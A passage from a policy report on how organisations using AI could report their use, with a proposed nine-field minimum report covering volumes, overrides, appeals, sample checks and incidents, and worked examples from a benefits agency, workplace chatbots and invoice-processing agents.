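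Another difficulty concerned materiality, the threshold above which a financial effect is large enough to report. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the changes, explains that a regulator may set this threshold or let the insurer use its own, provided the insurer discloses it. Insurers also set the criteria for what counts as high-risk. Letting insurers use their own thresholds saves work, since they already have them for other purposes. But two insurers with identical systems could report different numbers, and a regulator would have to read their explanations before comparing them.

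Insurers have objected to the workload. In one of the comment letters NAIC collected on an earlier draft, an industry group asked the regulators to drop Exhibit D, calling it "an overly burdensome manual process". The regulators kept it, but they let insurers point to answers they had already given another state, and submit an existing inventory of AI systems instead of filling in Exhibit A. Accepting existing inventories could make pooling harder if each one has a different format.

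State laws keep the answers confidential, so customers and researchers will not see them. NAIC planned to consider a final version at its autumn meeting in Dallas, scheduled for 14–17 November (*NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting*, 2026). Two of the pilot states have started separate work. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that California was asking insurers how they use AI. In December, Connecticut proposed that insurers continually test AI in underwriting and claims and be able to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). If Connecticut required insurers to report the results of these tests, it would get the kind of error rates that the questionnaire lacks.

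### Dependence on shared suppliers

Incident rates can look reassuring even when an industry is exposed to a very large failure. Suppose that 60 insurers each face a 1% chance a year that their claims software stops working. If each has its own supplier, one of them will have an outage about every 20 months. If all 60 depend on the same supplier, they will all have an outage at once, about every 100 years. The average number of outages per insurer is the same in both cases, so a supervisor can tell them apart only by knowing which supplier each insurer depends on.

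In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, proposed indicators for monitoring AI in finance. Some measure adoption, such as how many firms use AI and for which tasks. Others measure dependence on suppliers, including how many firms rely on the same one, how critical its service is to them and how easily they could replace it. The FSB found that many authorities had only begun to collect such information. They struggled to compare surveys from different countries because they lacked common definitions, and to judge how critical an outside AI service was.

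These gaps make it easy to underestimate concentration. In the example, the 60 insurers might buy their claims software from three vendors with 20 customers each, which looks like a competitive market. If all three vendors use the same language model, a fault in that model could still affect all 60 insurers. The American questionnaire probably wouldn't reveal this. Insurers name the vendors of their high-risk models and data sources, but no question explicitly covers whose model a vendor's product runs on. An insurer may not know, so the supervisor would have to ask the vendor.

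Imsirovic made a similar point to the insurance regulators. An insurer can find out whether it understands a supplier's system, whether it can test the system and intervene, and how hard it would be to switch to another. But it sees only its own dependence, so only someone who can combine many insurers' answers will notice when they all rely on one provider.

Some of the data could come from suppliers. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask the companies that host AI models how many minutes a month their services are unavailable, as Britain's financial regulator does with payment companies such as Visa. They acknowledge that competition already gives hosts a reason to avoid downtime. Governments could request such figures informally or require them by law. Britain's statistics office already receives combined data from payment companies, and a 2017 act lets it compel businesses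 to answer surveys. A voluntary arrangement is quicker to set up, but the companies that take part may not be typical.

Supervisors can also look at the tools available to AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, reviewed more than 177,000 such tools. Imsirovic told the regulators that tools that can change something in an outside system had grown from about a quarter of use to 65% in 16 months. The number of servers offering tools that could make payments had risen from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. Supervisors can use these figures to spot a new kind of risk early, without any paperwork for deployers. The figures do not show which banks or insurers use the tools, or how much money the agents move.

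### A vaccine that monitoring stopped

Monitoring has changed decisions about medicines. In 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. A difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

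The trials were too small to settle the question, but the vaccine soon reached far more infants. By July 1999, the national system for reporting problems after vaccination had received 15 reports of the obstruction. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, compared them with the number expected by coincidence. Infants sometimes develop the condition without the vaccine, and with about 1.5 million doses given, 14 to 16 would have done so within a week of a dose. Only about a dozen of the reports fell within that week.

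A simple threshold would therefore not have triggered an alarm. But the CDC knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably well above normal, and early results from other studies suggested the same. It recommended suspending the vaccine that month while researchers compared infants who had the condition with similar infants who did not. Their study confirmed the risk, later estimated at one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

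The decision depended on several things that AI monitoring still lacks. The CDC knew how many doses doctors had given and how common the condition was without the vaccine. It allowed for under-reporting, had a second source of data, and had the standing to tell doctors to stop. The decision also left American infants without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

### When nobody has to act

Reports are of little use if nobody is responsible for responding to them, and some may never arrive. New York City's helpline, for example, failed to pass on test complaints about hiring tools, so a supervisor relying on the enforcement department's figures would have concluded that applicants had few complaints.

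The same can happen inside a company. Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at NAIC's meetings, described a "nobody home" problem in which responsibility is spread across business units and vendors, and no one knows enough about the system to help a customer. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer who advises insurers, suggested Colorado's new AI law as a possible model. The law requires companies to name a trained person with the authority to override important automated decisions.

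Imsirovic suggested that regulators look at what an insurer did after its monitoring found a problem, such as adjusting a threshold, restricting the model or adding human review. In his view, a dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence of good oversight. When he asks insurers how they govern AI, they most consistently answer that a person is involved, and he learns most of this from conversation rather than documents. He would like companies to be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. An example would prove that a person can override the system, but a company could provide one even if this had happened only once in a million decisions. A count of overrides, with a check on how many were right, would be better evidence.

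Supervisors also need people who can act on reports. Dorothy Andrews of NAIC told the regulators that oversight requires enough staff and expertise to review reports, follow up on risks and enforce consequences. Stein and colleagues note that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. They do not explain the difference, though a plausible reason is that carrying out an investigation's recommendations takes money and authority.

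A supervisor could set out in advance what it will do at each alarm threshold. For the 50 hospitals, a named official might have a week after the thirteenth failure to ask the vendor which versions were involved and whether anything had changed. At 16 failures, the official could warn every hospital using the tool and order an audit of a sample of cases. At 20, a more senior person would have to decide whether to restrict the tool and publish the reasons, even if the decision was to do nothing. A single death with a clear cause should be enough to trigger this last step. The plan should specify what evidence the supervisor would need to lift a restriction, so that the vendor knows what it has to fix.

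## What the cases share, and a minimum report built from them

The table compares ten reporting systems for organisations that use AI, some of them voluntary in part.

| System | Tasks | Volumes | Overrides or reversals | Incidents or errors | Audience | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Yes | Licence counts from a few agencies | No | No | Public | Federal auditors |
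| British register | Yes | In words, when the record was written | No | No | Public | Government's own review |
| Australian statements | Whole agency only | No | No | No | Public | University researchers |
| London live facial recognition | Yes | Faces scanned | Not separately | False alerts | Public | Mayor's office; laboratory test |
| EU platform reports | Content moderation only | Posts removed | Reversals | Estimated error rates | Public | Yearly audit; dispute bodies |
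| US hospital device reports | No | No | No | Deaths and serious injuries | Manufacturer and regulator; public database | Researchers |
| New York City hiring audits | In part | Applicants, sometimes pooled | No | Selection rates by group only | Public | Paid auditor; state comptroller |
| US robotaxi reports | Driving only | Miles, in California or by choice | Takeovers after system failures, in California tests | Crashes | Regulators; public in part | Insurers' researchers |
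| EU AI Act (mostly from December 2027) | Public bodies | Intended frequency, from some deployers | No | Serious incidents | Mostly authorities and providers | National authorities |
| US insurance questionnaire | Yes | Models, not decisions | No | No | State regulators | State examiners |

Deployers state the purpose of their AI far more often than they count what it does. They tend to report volumes where a machine was already counting, as with faces, posts and miles. They report incidents mainly where a regulator oversaw the product before AI arrived, as with cars and medical devices. Few report both volumes and incidents for the same AI system, and none of the ten reporting systems requires a general count of overrides.

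Platforms, Waymo and London's police come closest to giving a full account of their AI use. Each uses AI for a narrow, repetitive task, and people outside the organisation can see many of the results. A reporting form modelled on their reports may not suit a bank or a school.

Many rules also let deployers decide whether they are covered, as the US "high-impact" rules and New York City's hiring law do. Outside checks have often found mistakes. GAO, the federal audit office, told 15 US agencies to complete or correct their AI inventories, and New York's comptroller found problems in published hiring audits that the city had missed.

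### Nine fields

The minimum report proposed here has nine fields and covers one system, doing one task in one organisation, over one year.

| Field | What the deployer reports | Case for including it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Permanent identifier, product, version, underlying model and main settings | Hospitals can pool failures only if they name the same product and version | Relist the system under a new name after a bad year |
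| Task and role | What the output is for, and whether the system informs, recommends or decides | Two US border and immigration agencies applied the "principal basis" test differently | Call a decision a recommendation |
| Volume | Decisions, scans, miles or people affected | A count of 927 US crashes meant little without mileage | Choose the unit that gives the biggest number |
| Overrides | Outputs that staff rejected or changed before they took effect | London's figures hide officers' rejections under "no action" | Tell staff to intervene less |
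| Appeals and reversals | Challenges to the year's decisions, and decisions undone | EU platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed | Make appeals difficult, or reject more of them |
| Sample check | Share of randomly chosen outputs, accepted and overridden, that staff handled correctly | Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney warnings about equally often, but were usually right only about allergies | Check easy cases, or let staff mark their own work |
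| Results by group | Outputs and overrides for the main groups affected | Eight of ten people whom London's cameras wrongly flagged were Black, but nobody could tell why | Merge groups until the gap disappears |
| Incidents and near misses | Number, type and severity | Waymo's cars entered closed roads without causing a reportable crash | Avoid looking, or leave out the worst part, as Cruise did |
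| Changes | New versions, corrections and withdrawals, with reasons | ICE retired a résumé tool within months of a screening error, and the public never learned whether the two were connected | Relabel a working system as a pilot |

Some of these tricks would show up in another field of the report. If an employer tells recruiters to stop overriding its hiring tool, the override count will fall, but the sample check should show more wrong rankings that recruiters accepted. Someone other than the deployer has to draw the sample, or at least be able to redraw it.

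A stable identifier makes renaming harder. OMB already forbids US agencies from giving a retired system's identifier to a new one. A minimum report would also need to require that a system keep its identifier for as long as anyone uses the system.

Logs can be used to check what a deployer says about a system's role. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard description of each AI agent that a bank uses, including how much it does without a person. Under their draft, a bank's claim about an agent's autonomy fails if the approval logs show that staff accept its actions reflexively. The same test would work for a tool that supposedly only advises a benefits officer. But Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which log patterns indicate careful review.

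Reports from affected people would provide another check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing reporting schemes typically require businesses to report but make it optional for the public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a scheme in which people report their experiences with a particular system and an administrator looks for patterns, as health officials do with suspected vaccine side effects. No such public scheme for AI was in mainstream use at the time.

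### Who receives what

The public should get totals for all nine fields, with small numbers combined across similar organisations so that nobody can identify a claimant or patient. People affected by a decision also need an individual notice that AI was involved.

A regulator should receive the full account of each incident in confidence, along with exact alert thresholds and access to logs on request. The developer needs the version, the settings and the input that caused the failure, with personal details removed. A template form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has separate boxes for a system's intended use and its actual use, and also covers the system's autonomy and the outside tools connected to it. These details would help a developer tell a defect from a use it never planned for.

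The EU AI Act requires a deployer to report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authority. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues for telling both at once, with safeguards for confidential material. This seems better because the provider has an interest in how the deployer describes the event. The authority would receive some reports of incidents that turn out to be user error, but it would also have an account written before the provider could influence it.

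### Full report or one line

A deployer should file the full report if an AI output is part of the process behind a decision about someone's income, job, health, liberty or legal rights. It should also do so if a mistake could injure someone, or if the system takes significant, irreversible actions. How much weight staff say they give the output should not matter. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the US inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test is "extremely narrow as a definition".

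Other uses need only one line, giving the product, its general purpose and the number of people who use it in a typical week.

The trigger for a full report should be how the software is used rather than which software it is. Software that prioritises incoming email, for example, is harmless in most offices. But if the inbox receives appeals from people who have lost their housing benefit, the office may not answer the appeal ranked last until after the claimant has been evicted. Someone has to notice that this inbox is different and file a full report for it.

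### A benefits agency's report

An invented agency uses software to look for invalid claims for housing support. An officer checks each claim that the software flags and then pays it in full, reduces it or refuses it. The agency pays all other claims without a check. Its public report might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Tool HB-07, a vendor's risk model; version 4.1 until 1 May, 4.2 until 11 June, then 4.3 |
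| Task and role | Recommends claims for checking; unflagged claims go straight to payment |
| Volume | 200,000 claims screened; 10,000 flagged |
| Overrides | Officers paid 6,000 flagged claims in full and refused or reduced 4,000 |
| Appeals and reversals | 800 appeals, 280 successful; 20 more reversals after the sample check |
| Sample check | Of 400 refusals or reductions, 48 were wrong, including 28 already reversed on appeal; of 300 flagged claims paid in full, 15 were invalid |
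| Results by group | Born abroad: 40,000 claims, 3,200 flags, 2,240 overrides. Others: 160,000 claims, 6,800 flags, 3,760 overrides |
| Incidents and near misses | One incident: version 4.2 misread a date and flagged 600 valid claims, which officers paid in full but up to five weeks late. Three near misses |
| Changes | Version 4.3 corrected the date error |

Officers overrode 60% of the flags, and the sample suggests they were right to do so about 95% of the time. A reader could conclude that a flag was weak evidence against a claimant and that officers were not simply deferring to the software.

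Officers still made mistakes. If 12% of all 4,000 refusals and reductions were wrong, as in the sample, about 480 people lost money that the agency owed them. (With a sample of 400, the true number could plausibly be from about 370 to 620.) Only 280 people won an appeal, so about 200 lost money wrongly and did not get it back by appealing. The sample check found 20 of them. The agency could not have found the rest from the override count or the appeals.

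The software flagged 8% of claims from people born abroad, compared with about 4% of other claims. Officers then overrode 70% of the flags on people born abroad and 55% of the others. This suggests that the software was worse at judging claims from people born abroad and would justify an investigation. It would not be proof, because officers may have treated the two groups differently.

The late payments show why incidents need their own field. All 600 claimants eventually received the full amount, so none of them had a refusal they could appeal.

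The report would not show whether the software made the agency fairer, since there are no figures for officers working alone. It would also not show how much the delays hurt people, or whether the software caught most invalid claims. The agency would give its regulator the evidence on invalid claims the software missed in confidence, because publishing it could help fraudsters.

Suppose the agency also checked 2,000 unflagged claims and found that 20 were invalid. At that rate, the software missed about 1,900 invalid claims among the 190,000 it did not flag. About 3,820 of the flagged claims were invalid, of which officers rightly refused or reduced 3,520 and wrongly paid 300 in full. The regulator could then estimate that the software had flagged about two-thirds of all invalid claims. The vendor would receive the misread dates, without names, so it could look for the same fault at other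 agencies.

### Staff with a general assistant

An engineering firm gives its 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. They use it to draft emails, check formulas, summarise contracts and do thousands of other things that nobody lists in advance. The firm could not report each use separately, and most would not interest readers.

The firm could report broad categories instead. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used software to sort about 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task. The messages came from 973 organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces. In a given week, more than half of active users used it to write documentation or technical text, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Some tasks, such as getting an overview of a topic, were common among users but accounted for few messages,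 so a firm should report each category's share of users as well as its share of messages. A large remainder fitted none of the biggest categories, so even a careful summary would leave a lot under "other".

Deciding what counts as one use is harder. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 105,000 Copilot conversations with a US government list of work activities. The average conversation involved 1.68 activities that the user wanted to accomplish and 3.26 that Copilot performed. A firm with 100,000 similar conversations could therefore report 100,000, 168,000 or 326,000 uses. Counting conversations is simplest, but the number of weekly users is better for comparing firms because it does not depend on how people divide their questions between chats.

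Overrides have little meaning here. An employee may delete a draft, rewrite half of it or paste it unchanged into a report, usually after the chatbot's log ends. Chatterji and colleagues could not see what happened to the work either. The one-line entry should leave overrides out, because readers could mistake a number for evidence of human review.

The main danger is that an important use goes unnoticed among the trivial ones. A manager who pastes ten CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best three is using it to screen job applicants, so the firm should file a full report. Software could search the logs for such cases, but it would produce many false hits. Suppose employees send 500,000 messages a month, and 1,000 of them ask the chatbot to judge a job applicant or colleague. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 900 correct hits and 4,990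 false ones. The firm would have to check a sample of the hits before publishing an estimate, and tell employees that it was doing so.

Searching employees' messages also threatens their privacy. Microsoft let the researchers see results only for groups of at least five users from at least five customers, and nobody read the conversations. A single firm cannot combine its data with that of four others, but it could set a minimum group size so that managers cannot identify an individual. Logs of the official chatbot would not cover employees' use of AI through personal accounts, a problem participants raised in workshops held by Rao and colleagues. An anonymous staff survey could give a rough estimate of that use.

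### Agents with few human approvals

Another firm uses AI agents to process supplier invoices. An agent reads an invoice, compares it with the order, emails the supplier about any difference and schedules the payment. One invoice may involve dozens of steps, and a person approves only the largest payments.

Here the task is "resolving supplier invoices", and a use is the handling of one invoice, from when the agent receives it until the agent finishes or hands it to a person. The firm should separately count actions that change something outside the agent, such as sending an email or making a payment. If the firm also counts every file the agent opens, it can make any error rate look tiny.

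Suppose the agents handle 50,000 invoices in a year. They take 2 million steps, 90,000 of which are emails, payments or other outside actions. Staff review 4,500 of these outside actions in advance and reject 90. They later have to undo or correct 1,350 of the outside actions that went ahead. The override rate is 2% of the actions that staff reviewed but only 0.1% of all outside actions. The reversal rate is 1.5% of outside actions, or less than 0.07% if the firm divides by every step. The firm should publish the raw counts, because these rates measure different things.

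When an agent acts immediately, staff will mostly correct it by reversing its actions afterwards. A low override count may then mean only that staff had few chances to object beforehand. Some actions, such as sending an email to a supplier, cannot be fully undone, so the firm should count these too.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows why approvals are a poor measure of oversight. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder work, and coding is easier to check than many other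 jobs.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than overriding them. In a sample of 500,000, people stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction 32% of the time, because the agent was slow or doing too much 17% of the time, and because they already had enough help 7% of the time. A firm that counts every interruption as an override would overstate how often staff disagreed with the agent. Firms should log the reasons for interruptions, at least for a sample.

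Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that approving every action becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks. It favours having people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and review actions in batches. A firm that uses agents should therefore report which actions need approval, how many actions its agents took without approval, and what later checks of those actions found.

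The model's developer could not write this report. In a separate analysis of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic could not reliably link the actions into complete tasks or see whether anyone checked the results later. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and it treats that figure as an upper limit.

The firm needs good logs to do better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of actions and giving each running agent its own lasting identifier. If one agent uses three others to help with an invoice, the firm can then count one use instead of four and find out which agent made a mistake.

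Some companies have too many agents to describe one by one. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which says that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such platforms, they propose a single description of the most that any agent can do, with software enforcing those limits. A breach by one agent would invalidate the description for all. The firm could file one report for the platform's limits and a full report for each task that meets the trigger, even if hundreds of agents share the work. The proposal is still a working draft, and the platform's limits don't show whether the agents do their jobs well.

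### Cost, secrecy and gaming

**Small organisations.** Vendors can fill in the version and volume automatically, but someone still has to check cases. At half an hour each, the benefits agency's 2,700 sampled claims would take 1,350 hours, less than a year's work for one person. A council with 500 claims and the same rates would have only ten refusals or reductions and could recheck them all in a day. Its results would mean little until a regulator combined them with those of other councils, and it would still have to train someone to apply the definitions. The need for this training, however few the cases, is the strongest reason to limit the full report to important decisions. A trial would also help, because a regulator could then drop any field that was expensive to produce or did not help anyone make a decision. Hsu and colleagues would stop their own programme if its descriptions failed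 the same test.

**Trade secrets.** Usage figures can be commercially valuable. Chatterji and colleagues studied only a random sample of OpenAI's publicly traded customers, to avoid revealing too much about OpenAI's business. But most of the nine fields concern how an organisation treats people rather than how a model works. A company could publish volumes in ranges or after a delay and give the regulator exact figures. It should not be able to withhold a whole report because one detail is secret. US agencies that waive a safeguard for a secret AI use must still publish the number of such uses, which is a good precedent. Ranges will not always protect a company with only one or two competitors, so regulators will sometimes have to accept less public detail.

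**Help for adversaries.** Knowing which claims the benefits agency flags would help a fraudster, so the agency should keep its criteria and thresholds out of the public report. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is an attractive target because it can contain personal data and details of access credentials. Encryption, limited access and deletion dates reduce that risk. Publishing totals also carries some risk, because a dishonest claimant might be encouraged to learn that the agency pays 95% of claims without a check. Publishing still seems the better choice for a benefits agency, because the totals show how many people the software affects, and an average flag rate of 5% does not tell a fraudster whether his own claim will be flagged. Police and cybersecurity teams may sometimes have good reason to give such totals only to a regulator.

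Organisations may change their behaviour to improve the figures they report. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that ordered about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly missed this target faced a fine. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Of all queries, 31% were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

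The company later halved the target, and its branches did so at different times, which let Gong and colleagues compare them. The lower target cut the number of queries by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Monthly sales by the sales staff rose by 7%. If the company had published only its number of queries, readers would have seen a decline in the use of AI and missed the improvement.

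This evidence comes from one company with an explicit quota, which a duty to publish a number does not impose. Regulators can reduce the pressure by setting no target for volumes or overrides and by reading each count alongside the sample check, but they cannot stop a manager from setting a private target. An employer might, for example, tell recruiters to override 5% of rankings so that its oversight looks healthy. Recruiters would then have to overrule some good rankings to reach that target, and the sample check would reveal this only if it covered enough of their overrides.
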